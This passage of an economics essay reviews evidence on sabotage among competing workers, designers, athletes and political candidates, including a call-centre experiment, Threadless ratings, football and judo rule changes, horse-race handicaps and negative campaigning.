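| Skipped a cold number and lied about it | 50% | 94% | 69% |
| Left a skipped number for the next caller | 31% | 63% | 47% |
| Removed a skipped number from the list | 31% | 69% | 50% |
| Pledges reported per caller | 1.25 | 2.19 | 2.88 |
| Money actually donated per caller | $22 | $75 | $413 |

The bonus almost doubled the share of callers who skipped a cold number and lied about it. If the bonus had no effect, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 6 times in 1,000. Half the callers on a flat wage also misreported calls, some perhaps by mistake. Without this comparison group, the bonus would have appeared to cause about twice as much misconduct as it did.

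The evidence of deliberate harm is weaker. The number of callers who marked a skipped number "no answer", which left it for their rival, rose from 5 out of 16 to 10 out of 16, a gap that chance would produce about 8 times in 100. But the number who removed a skipped number rose by about as much, from 5 to 11. Both lies save the same time, but only "no answer" also slows the rival, so anyone trying to harm the rival should have preferred it. Callers showed no such preference. Many may have wanted to reach the warm numbers sooner and ticked whichever box came to mind.

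Callers crossed off only 0.6 percent of the warm numbers they had not dialled, and the bonus had no measurable effect on this. In the model of the shop, c measures a person's reluctance to do each extra unit of harm. Here c seems to have been low for recording a false "no answer" and high for crossing off a likely donor, although each took a single tick and carried little risk of discovery.

The bonus's effect on output is less clear. Flory and colleagues conclude that relative pay raised productivity, but the increase in reported pledges was only marginally significant, and the increase in money donated could easily be due to chance. Only 68 of the people called gave anything, and their gifts ranged from $50 to $1,000, so a few generous donors could change a group's average.

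Higher base pay brought in significantly more money than the flat wage did. It also seems to have reduced misreporting, from 94 to 69 percent of callers, although the drop in sabotage alone could well be due to chance. The 69 percent is still well above the 50 percent on a flat wage, and the groups were too small to show that the remaining difference is zero. Flory and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the extra pay eliminated the misconduct caused by competition.

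A self-interested caller should have ignored the extra base pay, since winning was still worth $20. Flory and colleagues think that callers were returning a kindness, and that they extended it to their rivals as well as their employer. Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory workers, by contrast, worked harder when pay was generous but sabotaged each other about as much as before. A larger field experiment would be needed to settle whether generosity reduces harm to rivals.

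Flory and colleagues also let 17 other callers choose between the flat wage and the competition for a bonus. All but one chose the flat wage, though some may have done so because the bonus would have arrived a few days later.

### Tools that colleagues refuse to lend

In *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) used a survey of Australian employees and found that where promotion was worth more, employees helped each other less but put more effort into their own work.

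According to Drago and Garvey's 1993 draft of the same paper, 839 employees at 23 workplaces returned usable answers to the survey in 1988, a response rate of about 41 percent. Most worked in manufacturing. To avoid asking people how helpful they were themselves, the survey asked how often their fellow employees refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery. Of the 723 people in the main analysis, 56 percent answered "never" and about 9 percent answered "frequently" or "very frequently".

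In the theory behind the survey, whether workers help each other depends on who gets the credit. Suppose Ana helps Ben make one more sale. If the owner credits 30 percent of it to Ana and 70 percent to Ben, she falls 0.4 sales further behind him. Helping improves her position only if the owner gives her more than half the credit. Promotion should therefore discourage help less where supervisors know who helped whom. The survey results fit this prediction, since a larger prize reduced help less in groups that often met their supervisor to discuss targets.

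Drago and Garvey had no direct measure of what a promotion was worth. They estimated each person's normal earnings from schooling, occupation, time in the job and similar facts, and treated any pay above this as winnings from past promotions. They then averaged these winnings over everyone in a work group to get the expected prize.

They report that, in groups whose members had been in their jobs longest, a worker had a 51.5 percent chance of saying that colleagues never refused to lend tools when the average prize was about $30 a week. Raising the prize to about $63 lowered this to 41.6 percent. The fall was smaller, to 47.3 percent, after they allowed for how the prize's effect varied with supervision and task variety.

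Resentment over unequal pay might also make people less helpful in general. But resentful workers should also do less of their own work, and absences were lower where the prize was larger. A simple measure of pay inequality did not predict refusals either. These checks make the promotion explanation more plausible, but a survey taken at one time cannot rule out other differences between the groups. Pay that schooling and experience do not explain may reflect skill or bargaining power as well as promotion.

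Even if promotion was the cause, refusing to lend a tool may be withheld help rather than sabotage, and employees may withhold help for reasons other than ranking. In *Helpless in finance*, Brown and Heywood (2009) surveyed bank and other finance employees whose pay depended on their own performance. Those who said they did not help their colleagues earned more, and so did those who said their colleagues helped them. An employee can therefore gain from taking help and giving none, even if no ranking is at stake.

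### Designers who rate their rivals

In some online contests, contestants rate each other's work, as the students in Carpenter and colleagues' envelope experiment did. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* analyses 38 million ratings from 511 weekly T-shirt design contests that the company Threadless ran between 2001 and 2011. The data cover about 75,000 designers, who rated each other's work from zero to five stars and never learned who had given which rating. Threadless chose several winners a week from the designs with the highest average ratings.

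Designers often rated entries in weeks when they had no design of their own in the contest. Researchers can therefore compare the ratings the same person gives when competing and when not, and the ratings competitors and non-competitors give the same design. These comparisons should keep low ratings caused by a harsh critic or a bad design from being mistaken for sabotage.

Designers were on average 0.8 percentage points less likely to give an entry zero stars when they were competing. But skilled designers became up to 6 points more likely to give zero stars to other highly skilled designers, their most serious threats, though they were lenient with weaker ones. This fits the theory of targeting better than it fits general hostility to rivals.

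In 2005 Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 without warning. In the six months before the change, designers were 3.7 percentage points less likely to give zero stars when they were competing, but in the six months after, they were only 1.5 points less likely. The larger prize made competitors harsher, as theory predicts, but on average it reduced their leniency without leading to sabotage.

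Self-promotion was far more common. Of the designers who could rate their own entry while rating others, 86 percent did so, and 97 percent of these ratings were five stars. Overconfidence probably doesn't explain all of this. When Threadless began to drop low-rated designs before the end of the week, designers started rating their own work earlier, when an extra five-star rating could keep it in the contest.

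Sabotage was less common than self-promotion but had a larger effect on the results. Removing the estimated sabotage would change the top-rated design in 12 percent of contests, and in 25 percent of close ones. Removing self-promotion would change it in 1.4 percent of contests. Self-promotion largely cancels out if nearly everyone gives themselves five stars, whereas sabotage mainly affected the strongest entries.

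After suffering an unusually large amount of sabotage, the least skilled fifth of designers were about 16 percent less likely to enter the next contest, while the most skilled fifth were about 12 percent more likely, perhaps because they enjoyed a fierce contest. However, the amount of sabotage is an estimate based on how many more zeros each design received than the model predicted, and some of those zeros may have reflected honest dislike.

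Threadless provides much more data than the call centre, and it records people's actual behaviour, whereas the Australian survey relies on workers' reports about their colleagues. But Threadless designers were not employees who had to keep working together, and they could harm a rival with one anonymous click.

### Forced ranking at Microsoft

Sabotage under forced ranking is the best-known workplace example, but also one of the least well measured. Forced ranking requires managers to give a fixed share of their staff high grades and a fixed share low ones, so one employee's good grade leaves fewer for the others. Microsoft used such a system, and Flory and colleagues quote a worker there, from a 2012 Vanity Fair article, who said that people would "openly sabotage other people's efforts". The worker also admitted withholding enough information from colleagues to stop them from getting ahead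 in the rankings.

The worker accused other people of sabotage without saying what they did, but admitted to personally withholding help. The admission is more convincing because it is unflattering and describes the worker's own conduct. Even so, it shows only that ranking gave one person a motive. Such accounts don't show how many people behaved this way, or whether they would have done so in another large company without forced ranking.

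Microsoft abolished its ranking system in 2013, after heavy criticism of the adversarial atmosphere it had created. The decision doesn't show how much sabotage the ranking had caused. Finding that out would have required measuring how employees treated each other before and after the change.

### Fruit pickers who held back

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a British fruit farm. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied pickers whose pay per kilogram fell as the average output in their field rose. Anyone who picked faster earned more but reduced everyone else's rate. During the season, the farm switched to a piece rate that did not depend on others' output.

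The average picker was at least 50 percent more productive under the piece rate. Under relative pay, pickers had held back to avoid lowering their colleagues' pay, especially when working beside friends. Working beside friends had no such effect under the piece rate, when fast work no longer reduced anyone else's pay. Better fruit or more experience is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

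The pickers held back only when they could see each other work, and not when they were picking a fruit whose tall, dense bushes hid them from each other. If they had held back simply out of kindness, to protect their friends' earnings, the bushes would have made no difference. They were probably restraining themselves on the understanding that others would do the same, or to avoid the disapproval of people around them.

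Friends can affect how hard people work even when nobody's pay depends on anyone else's. In *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) found that workers were more productive beside friends who were more able than they were, and less productive beside less able friends. These two effects could largely cancel out in a comparison that counted only how many friends were nearby.

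The farm study shows that relative pay does not always set workers against each other. It also shows that an employer can lose from cooperation, since the pickers' restraint helped them earn similar pay for less work while the farm got less fruit. However, Bandiera and colleagues measured how fast people picked, not whether they damaged each other's work, so the study cannot rule out that relative pay caused some sabotage.

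### What decides between harming and sparing

A small change to the shop model shows when concern for a colleague is enough to stop sabotage. Let π be the weight that Ana puts on Ben's pay compared with her own. It could reflect friendship or a fear of his disapproval. Under the linear contract, each unit of harm earns Ana d but costs Ben b, so she chooses

e = b − πd and s = (d − πb)/k.

With b = 1, d = 0.4 and k = 2, as before, a π of 0.2 halves her sabotage from 0.2 to 0.1 units and lowers her effort only from 1 to 0.92. A π of 0.4 reduces her sabotage to zero.

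In a tournament, the same concern has less effect on sabotage and more on effort. Whatever Ana gains from a higher chance of winning, Ben loses. Both effort and sabotage therefore fall by the fraction π, so when π is 0.4, 60 percent of the sabotage remains. Friendly colleagues may refrain from sabotaging each other under mild relative pay but still do it when competing for a single promotion.

Self-interested people can also refrain from sabotage if they expect to compete again. In the two-person example, each loses 0.25 when they sabotage each other, so both would gain from a truce. If Ana breaks it, she gains about 0.24 this year, but Ben will presumably retaliate, and she would then lose 0.25 in each later year. If they compete for the same prize every year and she cares about future years as much as this one, she does better by keeping the truce when the rivalry has at least about an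 even chance of continuing each year.

The truce also requires Ben to notice the harm and know who did it. This could be why visibility mattered so much on the farm. In the call centre, the rival worked a later shift, could not retaliate, and would probably have blamed the list. Threadless ratings were anonymous too, although the same people repeatedly competed against each other there.

In Drago and Garvey's draft, a larger prize reduced help most among long-serving employees, even though a truce can prevent harm among colleagues who know each other well. One reason may be that these employees had better prospects of promotion. Another is that contestants gain nothing from helping each other when only rank counts, whereas a truce at least saves them the effort of doing harm. Under a piece rate, by contrast, two colleagues who help each other both sell more and earn more.

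People also seem to avoid harm they can't excuse to themselves. Callers left bad numbers for a rival but rarely destroyed good ones. Similarly, students in the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues were more willing to give low ratings for quality than to report false counts.

### The accusation against a ByteDance intern

A case at ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether sabotage was motivated by rank. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for having "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). It had ended the internship in August, according to Particle.news' *ByteDance Sues Former Intern for $1.1 Million Over AI Project Sabotage*, a summary of other news reports. Posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media before the company confirmed it, and the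 public might never have heard of the case without them.

ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, and for such a large sum. The company also demanded a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a Beijing court accepted the case, as Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. In December, a paper with the intern as first author won an award from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024). News coverage from late 2024 reports no judgment, so the code tampering is only ByteDance's allegation.

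According to Particle.news's summary, ByteDance said the intern was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources. Even if this is true, it is consistent with several motives. The intern might have wanted revenge on the company, or hoped to free up computing time by stopping other people's work. The intern might also have wanted to get ahead of colleagues, but the reported complaint doesn't mention a ranking or a rival.

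To tell these motives apart, an outsider would need to know whose work the alleged tampering disrupted and whether those people were competing with the intern for computing time, credit or a job.

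## Sabotage in professional sport

Outsiders know many of the facts about a sports match that are missing from the ByteDance case. They can see who is competing with whom and for what, and an official records offences as they happen. World rankings and betting odds show how good each side was before the start. Governing bodies also sometimes change their rules. If a new rule makes winning more valuable or punishes an offence less severely, economists can treat the change as a natural experiment and compare behaviour before and after it.

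Fouls are an imperfect measure of sabotage because some are accidental. A defender who deliberately trips an attacker to prevent a goal sabotages the other team, but the referee also records a foul when a defender tries to win the ball fairly and arrives a moment late. Players who try harder probably make more such mistakes, so more fouls do not necessarily mean more sabotage.

Some sabotage also goes unrecorded. In *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010) recall the 2006 World Cup final, in which Italy's Marco Materazzi provoked France's Zinedine Zidane into an act of aggression. The referee sent Zidane off, leaving France with ten men for the rest of the match. Del Corral and colleagues regard this as successful sabotage by Italy, but in a count of red cards it would appear as an offence by France.

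### Three points for a win

To encourage attacking football, the Spanish league began awarding three points for a win instead of two in the 1995–96 season. A draw still earned one point and a defeat none.

The new rule made a lead more valuable. A team that conceded a late equaliser when leading by one goal now lost two points instead of one, while a team trailing by one goal still gained only one point by equalising. When the score was level, the difference between scoring a late winner and conceding one rose from two points to three. If larger prizes cause more sabotage, sabotage should have increased most among teams that were ahead.

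Del Corral and colleagues counted how often referees sent players off in the last season under the old rule and the first season under the new one. The table shows their figures alongside the number of points that depended on a late goal.

| Team's position | Points at stake, 1994–95 | Points at stake, 1995–96 | Dismissals per match, 1994–95 | Dismissals per match, 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
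| Ahead | 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Level | 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Behind | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Dismissals rose most among leading teams, for whom the stakes had doubled. Referees sent off about 27 of their players in the 380 matches of the first season and about 60 in the 462 matches of the second. If the rule had made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about once in 100 times. The fall in dismissals among losing teams could easily be due to chance. Del Corral and colleagues report much greater certainty, but they calculated their margins of error by treating each season as a single independent group, and two groups are too few to estimate those margins reliably.

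Teams may also have spent more time in the lead in one season than in the other. Del Corral and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of a dismissal in each minute, allowing for the stage of the match, the teams and the referee. On average, a team had about a 0.23 percent chance of having a player sent off in a given minute. The chance was 0.05 percentage points lower for a leading team than for a level one in 1994–95, and 0.04 percentage points higher in 1995–96.

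Stricter refereeing is an unlikely explanation, because it should have increased dismissals among losing teams too. Honest defending is harder to rule out. A team with more to protect probably spends more of the match tackling, and some tackles go wrong. Del Corral and colleagues expected extra defensive effort to lead to some illegal play. The larger prize probably did increase illegal play, but it is unclear from the figures how much of it was deliberate.

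Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, studied the same change but added a control. They measured how teams' behaviour changed in the league and subtracted any change in the same teams' behaviour in a competition whose incentives stayed the same. This removes the influence of anything that affected both competitions equally, such as a general trend toward rougher play.

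They found that teams attacked more under the new rule but also did substantially more to stop their opponents, so the number of goals did not change. Once ahead, teams used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Palacios-Huerta returned to the subject in a 2014 book. According to Dawson's *Book Review* (2014), the book reports significant increases in both fouls and yellow cards, which are cautions for less serious offences.

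The two teams of researchers disagree about which seasons to compare. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used 1994–95 and 1998–99, to give clubs time to adjust. Del Corral and colleagues object that by 1998–99 FIFA, football's world governing body, had also told referees to send players off for tackling from behind. But that rule presumably applied in both of the competitions Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared, so their method should remove most of its effect. Del Corral and colleagues avoid the problem by using adjacent seasons, but they have no second competition for comparison. Both studies found more offences, which is reassuring because they have different weaknesses.

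Line-ups are weaker evidence of sabotage than fouls, and the findings on them conflict. In *Home-team response to the three-point victory rule*, Varela Quintana, del Corral and Prieto Rodríguez (2018) compared the Italian and French leagues with the German and Spanish leagues as a control group. Under the three-point rule, teams started matches with more forwards relative to defenders. But referees' punishments rose more for home teams than for visiting teams, so more attacking line-ups did not mean cleaner play.

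Teams can start with an attacking line-up and still defend later. According to strategy+business' *What the Beautiful Game Reveals about the Dismal Science*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams attacked until they scored their first goal and then protected the lead. This would fit the results of *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer*, which studied many European championships between 1990 and 1997 and found that the three-points-for-a-win rule reduced draws but did not increase goals.

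Harbring and Irlenbusch similarly found in the laboratory that extra sabotage cancelled most of the extra effort that a larger prize produced. In football, however, legal defending may account for many of the missing goals.

The public seems to have disliked the result. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that the rule change reduced attendance, and that teams that committed more sabotage drew smaller crowds when they played away. Part of the harm from their rough play therefore fell on the home club.

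### A free first offence in judo

A rule change in judo reduced the penalty for an offence without changing the prize. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, analysed all 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 world championships, the last before the change and the first after it.

A judo fighter wins at once with an ippon, the score for a perfect throw or a long enough hold. The lower scores are, in descending order, the waza-ari, the yuko and, until the end of 2008, the koka. If nobody scores an ippon in five minutes, the fighter with the best score wins. Two waza-ari make an ippon, but otherwise no number of lower scores can beat a single higher one.

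Judo referees punish minor offences, such as bending back an opponent's finger to break a grip, with a penalty called a shido. In 2007 the first shido gave the opponent a koka, the second replaced it with a yuko, the third with a waza-ari and the fourth with an ippon, which ended the fight. In 2009 the koka no longer existed, so the first shido became a warning that gave the opponent no score. Later shidos had the same consequences as before.

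| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no shido | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with one | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average number per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to a fighter's first shido | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights that a shido decided | 10.6% | 17.3% |

The average number of penalties more than doubled. A trend in the sport is unlikely to explain the increase, since the average had been falling between 2003 and 2007. In the model of the shop, such an increase occurs when c, the extra cost of doing any harm at all, falls.

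The increase in second and later penalties is harder to explain. A second shido gave the opponent a yuko in both years. The first shido had already given the opponent a koka in 2007, but it gave nothing in 2009. Going from one penalty to two therefore helped the opponent more in 2009, if anything, yet the share of fighters who did so tripled. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the first offence, which no longer gave the opponent a score, the first time they were in trouble and later found that they needed another.

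Referees may have changed too. An official who knows that the first penalty is only a warning may give it sooner and for lesser offences. About a third of the fighters in each year, 33.7 percent in 2007 and 30.3 percent in 2009, committed enough offences to give their opponent a score, which fits both explanations. Fighters may have taken advantage of the free warning but been as careful as before about the penalties that counted, or referees may have given an extra warning before those penalties. The records contain only the penalties that referees gave, so they cannot show which happened.

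Abolishing the koka also changed the reward for effort. A fighter who threw an opponent onto one shoulder earned a koka in 2007 and nothing in 2009. With less to gain from small attacks, some fighters may have become more passive and been penalized for it.

Passivity also complicates the measure. Referees give a shido for an excessively defensive posture, leaving the contest area, not fighting enough and bending the opponent's fingers. Balafoutas and colleagues treat all of these as sabotage because they hinder the opponent's attack without adding to the offender's own score. Bending a finger clearly fits the definition, but a fighter who merely avoids action is closer to a football team defending its own goal, even though judo's rules forbid such passivity.

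Fighters collected more penalties against opponents with a higher world ranking, and better fighters collected slightly fewer. In the statistical model, the opponent's ability had more than two and a half times as large an effect as the fighter's own. Theories of targeting predict that able contestants suffer more sabotage, but strong opponents also attack more, which pushes weaker fighters into the kind of passive defence that referees punish. Men and women received about the same number of penalties, unlike in the experiments where men chose more sabotage.

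Balafoutas and colleagues surveyed 115 people at a tournament in Amsterdam in 2011 to find out whether spectators minded. About 80 of them rated a series of statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The average rating was 1.47 for wanting to see as many shido as possible and 4.16 for preferring scores that come from an attack. The first result is not very informative, because few people would agree that they want as many penalties as possible in any sport. The survey is more convincing alongside the scoring data, which show that fighters earned 1.31 of the three higher scores per fight by attacking in 2007 and 1.21 in 2009, so spectators saw less of what they said they liked. The fall in football attendance is still better evidence of a loss to the public, because it reflects what people did and not only what they said.

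### Why weaker teams foul more

In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013) argue that weaker contestants substitute sabotage for productive effort, which would explain why the weaker side did more harm in judo. Better players gain more from each unit of productive effort, so they lose more by spending their energy on sabotage instead.

For example, suppose each team has one unit of energy to divide between playing and fouling, and both have diminishing returns. Energy e spent on playing adds a√e to the team's lead, where a is its ability, and energy s spent on fouling adds √s. The team does best when e is a² times s. A team with an ability of 1 divides its energy equally, while a team with an ability of 2 puts 80 percent into playing and 20 percent into fouling. The argument depends on playing and fouling drawing on the same supply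 of energy. If each had its own supply, both teams would foul equally.

Deutscher and colleagues studied sabotage in German professional football. An early version of the work by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, covers 765 matches from the 2005–06 to 2007–08 seasons. They used betting odds to measure how unequal two teams were, successful tackles to measure productive effort, and each team's share of the fouls to measure sabotage. Favourites won more tackles fairly, and underdogs committed more fouls.

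The result is what the theory predicts, but it would also appear if no team behaved strategically. Winning a tackle takes skill as well as effort, so better players should win more of them even if both sides try equally hard. Slower players arrive late more often and so commit more accidental fouls. Weaker teams also tend to have the ball less, and players seldom foul when their own team has it. Betting odds measure ability well, but they cannot show whether a team fouls deliberately.

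*Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* (Kempa and Rusch, 2019), a later study of European football, also found that weaker teams committed more offences. In addition, it found that punishment deterred misconduct. Clumsiness alone would not explain this deterrence, because players can respond to punishment only if they have some control over what they do.

Timing is another way to tell whether fouls are calculated or clumsy, but the evidence is mixed. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, players seem to judge almost instantly whether an attack is dangerous enough to be worth a foul. But they were also 67 percent more likely to foul just after losing the ball, which looks more like temper. They were 12 percent more likely to foul when their team was ahead. INSEAD Knowledge attributes this to an irrational fear of loss, but it may be sensible under the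 three-point rule, since the leading team loses two points if its opponent equalises, while the opponent gains only one.

*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* (2023) also found signs of both strategic fouling and frustration. Referees gave the most yellow cards when one goal separated the teams, and teams fouled less as the gap widened, as they would if they fouled to affect the result. Yet favourites who were losing badly increased their unsporting behaviour more than losing underdogs did. A favourite with little chance of recovering has little to gain from a foul, so frustration seems a better explanation. Red cards did not depend on the score or the teams' relative strength, which is a reason for caution about the Spanish evidence on dismissals, drawn from one pair of seasons.

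*Dirty Air, Dirty Play* (Hirsch, 2026) combined records of German players from 2009 to 2024 with hourly pollution readings at the place and time of kick-off, and found that players committed more fouls when there were more fine particles in the air. Hirsch calls the fouls sabotage, but polluted air doesn't make winning more valuable, so the result suggests that fouls depend on irritability or tiredness as well as strategy. Motive is hard to infer from the number of fouls alone, so a study of incentives needs a comparison in which only the incentive changes.

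### Handicaps and close races

In many British horse races, the better horses carry more weight to give all the runners a similar chance of winning. Organisers do this because contestants tend to try harder when the result is in doubt. Brown and Chowdhury (2016), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, used a theoretical model to show that such handicaps can also increase sabotage. They then examined 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012 and found that handicaps brought more interference, in which one runner impedes another.

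This is because a small advantage is more likely to decide a close contest. Suppose Ben averages four more sales than Ana in the shop, for reasons that neither can change. With luck spread over a range of width 10, one more sale for Ana, or one fewer for Ben, raises her chance of winning by 6 percentage points. If they were level, the same change would raise it by 10 points. The owner can make them level by adding four sales to Ana's tally. The table shows the effect, with a prize of 10 and k equal to 2 as before. It leaves out Ben's four extra sales, which the shop receives in either case.

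| Per person | Ben four sales ahead | Ana credited with four sales |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Sabotage | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Output after sabotage | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Surplus after all costs | 0.03 | −0.25 |
| Surplus if sabotage were impossible | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Levelling the contest increases output even with sabotage, so an owner who looked only at sales would approve of it. But once the costs of effort and sabotage are included, levelling benefits the shop and its workers only if the workers cannot easily harm each other. With a prize of 10, k must be more than 9, meaning that sabotage must cost more than nine times as much as effort.

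This is consistent with the German finding that underdogs foul more, because a contest between unequal rivals can have less sabotage in total even if the weaker side does most of it. Deutscher and colleagues compared the two sides within a match, whereas Brown and Chowdhury compared races with and without handicaps. Prinz and colleagues also found that matches between unequal teams were less intense.

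Interference in horse racing can be accidental. Evenly matched horses run closer together, so they are more likely to get in each other's way even if no jockey intends it. Stewards, who act as referees, may also look more carefully at a close finish, where a slight bump could have changed the winner. Either could explain part of the increase in recorded interference among evenly matched horses.

Chowdhury and Gürtler raise the same concern about affirmative action (policies that help disadvantaged groups compete). Organisers may hesitate to use such policies if they increase sabotage. The benefits are also uncertain, since Chowdhury, Danilov and Kocher (2023) found that affirmative action did not necessarily make people work harder in a laboratory tournament that allowed sabotage.

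In the model, sabotage depends only on how close the contest is, so the races don't show that helping weaker contestants itself provokes harm. Ana and Ben would sabotage each other just as much if Ana had caught up through training, or if they had been equally good from the start. An employer who lets two equally able people compete for a promotion already accepts this risk.

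## Negative campaigning in elections

An election for a single office is a tournament in which voters decide the order. The winner takes the same office whether the margin is one vote or ten thousand, and the runner-up gets nothing. Suppose Ana and Ben run against each other for mayor. Ana can get ahead by giving people reasons to vote for her or by giving Ben's supporters reasons to abandon him. In negative campaigning, a candidate spends money on messages that attack an opponent, trying to win by lowering the opponent's vote. This fits the definition of sabotage even if the messages are true.

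Negative campaigning is also common. In the 2004 US presidential campaign, John Kerry and George W. Bush together spent $522 million, about 70 percent of it on negative advertising (Gandhi, Iorio and Urban 2016, *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*).

Unlike most sabotage at work, a political attack succeeds only if people hear it, which makes attacks much easier for researchers to count. It also means voters can punish the attacker, an effect political scientists call backlash. A candidate who attacks a rival therefore spends money and may also lose votes.

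### How candidates divide a campaign budget

In *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, Skaperdas and Grofman (1995) analysed a model in which candidates divide a fixed budget between promoting themselves and attacking an opponent. Promotion wins over undecided voters, with diminishing returns. An attack drives away some of the opponent's supporters but also, through backlash, some of the attacker's own.

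Suppose a town has 1,000 voters. Ben starts with 400 supporters and Ana with 300, and the other 300 are undecided. A candidate who spends a share e of the budget on promotion wins 120√e of the undecided voters. Spending the whole budget on attacks would drive away 30 percent of the opponent's supporters and 5 percent of the candidate's own, and a smaller attack would drive away proportionally fewer. Anyone who abandons a candidate does not vote.

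If Ana spent her whole budget on attacks, Ben would lose 120 votes and she would lose 15, so she would gain 105 on him. If Ben did the same, Ana would lose 90 votes and he would lose 20, so he would gain 70 on her. Each candidate does best when a little more spending on promotion would gain as much as a little more on attacks. If e is the share of the budget spent on promotion, this happens when 60/√e equals 105 for Ana and 70 for Ben. Ana therefore spends about 67 percent of her budget on attacks and Ben about 27 percent. Ben, the front-runner, attacks less because Ana has fewer supporters to lose and he has more of his own to offend.

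Now suppose Carla also runs and has only 100 supporters. Skaperdas and Grofman found that in a three-way race nobody attacks the weaker of two opponents. Ana could drive away up to 120 of Ben's supporters but only 30 of Carla's, and Ben is the one she has to beat. Ben attacks Ana for the same reasons. A distant third candidate like Carla attacks nobody, although the trailing candidate in a two-way race is the more aggressive one. If Carla brought Ben down, she would still be behind Ana, whereas each undecided voter she wins brings her closer to both.

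Research on real campaigns broadly supports the two-way prediction. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) summarises earlier studies, which found that candidates are more likely to attack when they trail in the polls, have less money than their rivals or face an incumbent. These conditions often occur together, and challengers might attack more even when level in the polls, because an incumbent has a record to attack.

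Campaigns are also more negative when the race is close. Banda (2021), in *Reexamining the Effects of Electoral Competition on Negative Advertising*, found this in 374 campaigns for the US Senate and state governorships between 2000 and 2018. As in the handicapped horse races, a small advantage is more likely to decide the result when the contestants are evenly matched.

### Fewer attacks in larger fields

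If Ana attacks Ben, their rival Carla benefits without any effort of her own. Konrad therefore expects less sabotage in larger contests. Elections can test this reasoning directly, unlike Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory tournaments, because candidates can choose whom to attack.

Gandhi and colleagues studied party primaries for the US House, Senate and governorships, because general elections nearly always have only two serious candidates. They matched candidates to records of television ads from 2002, 2004 and 2008. Coders had noted whether each ad promoted a candidate, attacked an opponent or did both. The table counts only candidates who won at least 10 percent of the vote.

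| Serious candidates | Races | Ads that attacked an opponent at all | Ads that only attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 177 | 41% | 17% |
| 3 | 96 | 18% | 8% |
| 4 | 29 | 17% | 8% |
| 5 or more | 8 | 12% | 0% |

In the shop example, the value of harming one rival halves when a third contestant joins. In these elections, the share of attack ads fell by slightly more than half with a third candidate. A fourth candidate made almost no further difference, although theory predicts another drop. The figure for the largest fields comes from only eight races.

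The difference between two-way and larger races remained at about 25 percentage points after Gandhi and colleagues allowed for incumbency, party, type of office and time left before the vote. But two-way races may also be closer, and the difference fell to 9 points when the researchers compared races with similar winning margins.

Their count of serious candidates is also a problem because it depends on the final vote. If attacks push a third candidate below 10 percent, a negative three-way race is recorded as a negative two-way race. Counting everyone on the ballot avoids this but includes candidates nobody considers a threat. With that count, and with winning margins matched, the difference disappears. The evidence supports dilution, but the effect is probably much smaller than it appears in the table.

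After the first negative ad, the opponent responded with one in 51 percent of two-way races, while either of the two opponents did so in only 21 percent of three-way races. Even candidates who had been attacked were evidently less willing to retaliate when a third candidate could benefit. Politicians in a crowded primary might also hold back because they belong to the same party, and breaking an understanding to keep the race clean would make them several enemies at once. But if this were the only reason, their restraint should have ended with the first attack.

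Gandhi and colleagues also cite a study by Ridout and Walter, which found that campaigns in New Zealand became more positive after the country adopted a more proportional electoral system in 1996. The reform increased the number of parties and also made seats depend more on a party's share of the vote and less on who came first in each district. Either change could have reduced attacks.

### An attack that helped a bystander

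Galasso and colleagues tested how one candidate's attack on another affects a third candidate in a real election. In 2015 Armando Lamberti, a candidate for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a southern Italian town of about 55,000 people, let them randomise part of his campaign. Over three weeks, 20 volunteers knocked on doors and left leaflets. In 18 of the town's 55 precincts they promised more dialogue, transparency and local services under Lamberti. In another 18 they accused the incumbent, Marco Galdi, of waste, high taxes and debt. They did not visit the other 19. Lamberti approved both messages but did not know which precincts received which.

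The researchers also ran an online experiment in which 2,971 Italians imagined voting in a fictional town called Castelgufo. Actors played the candidates in campaign videos. Some participants saw a challenger present his own plans, while others saw him criticise the incumbent on the same subjects. The table shows the results for races with three main candidates.

| Share of the vote | Cava, positive message | Cava, attack | Castelgufo, positive message | Castelgufo, attack |
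|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent (the target) | 24.7% | 24.3% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Challenger who attacked or stayed positive | 15.2% | 14.3% | 29.4% | 17.0% |
| Uninvolved challenger | 27.6% | 31.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

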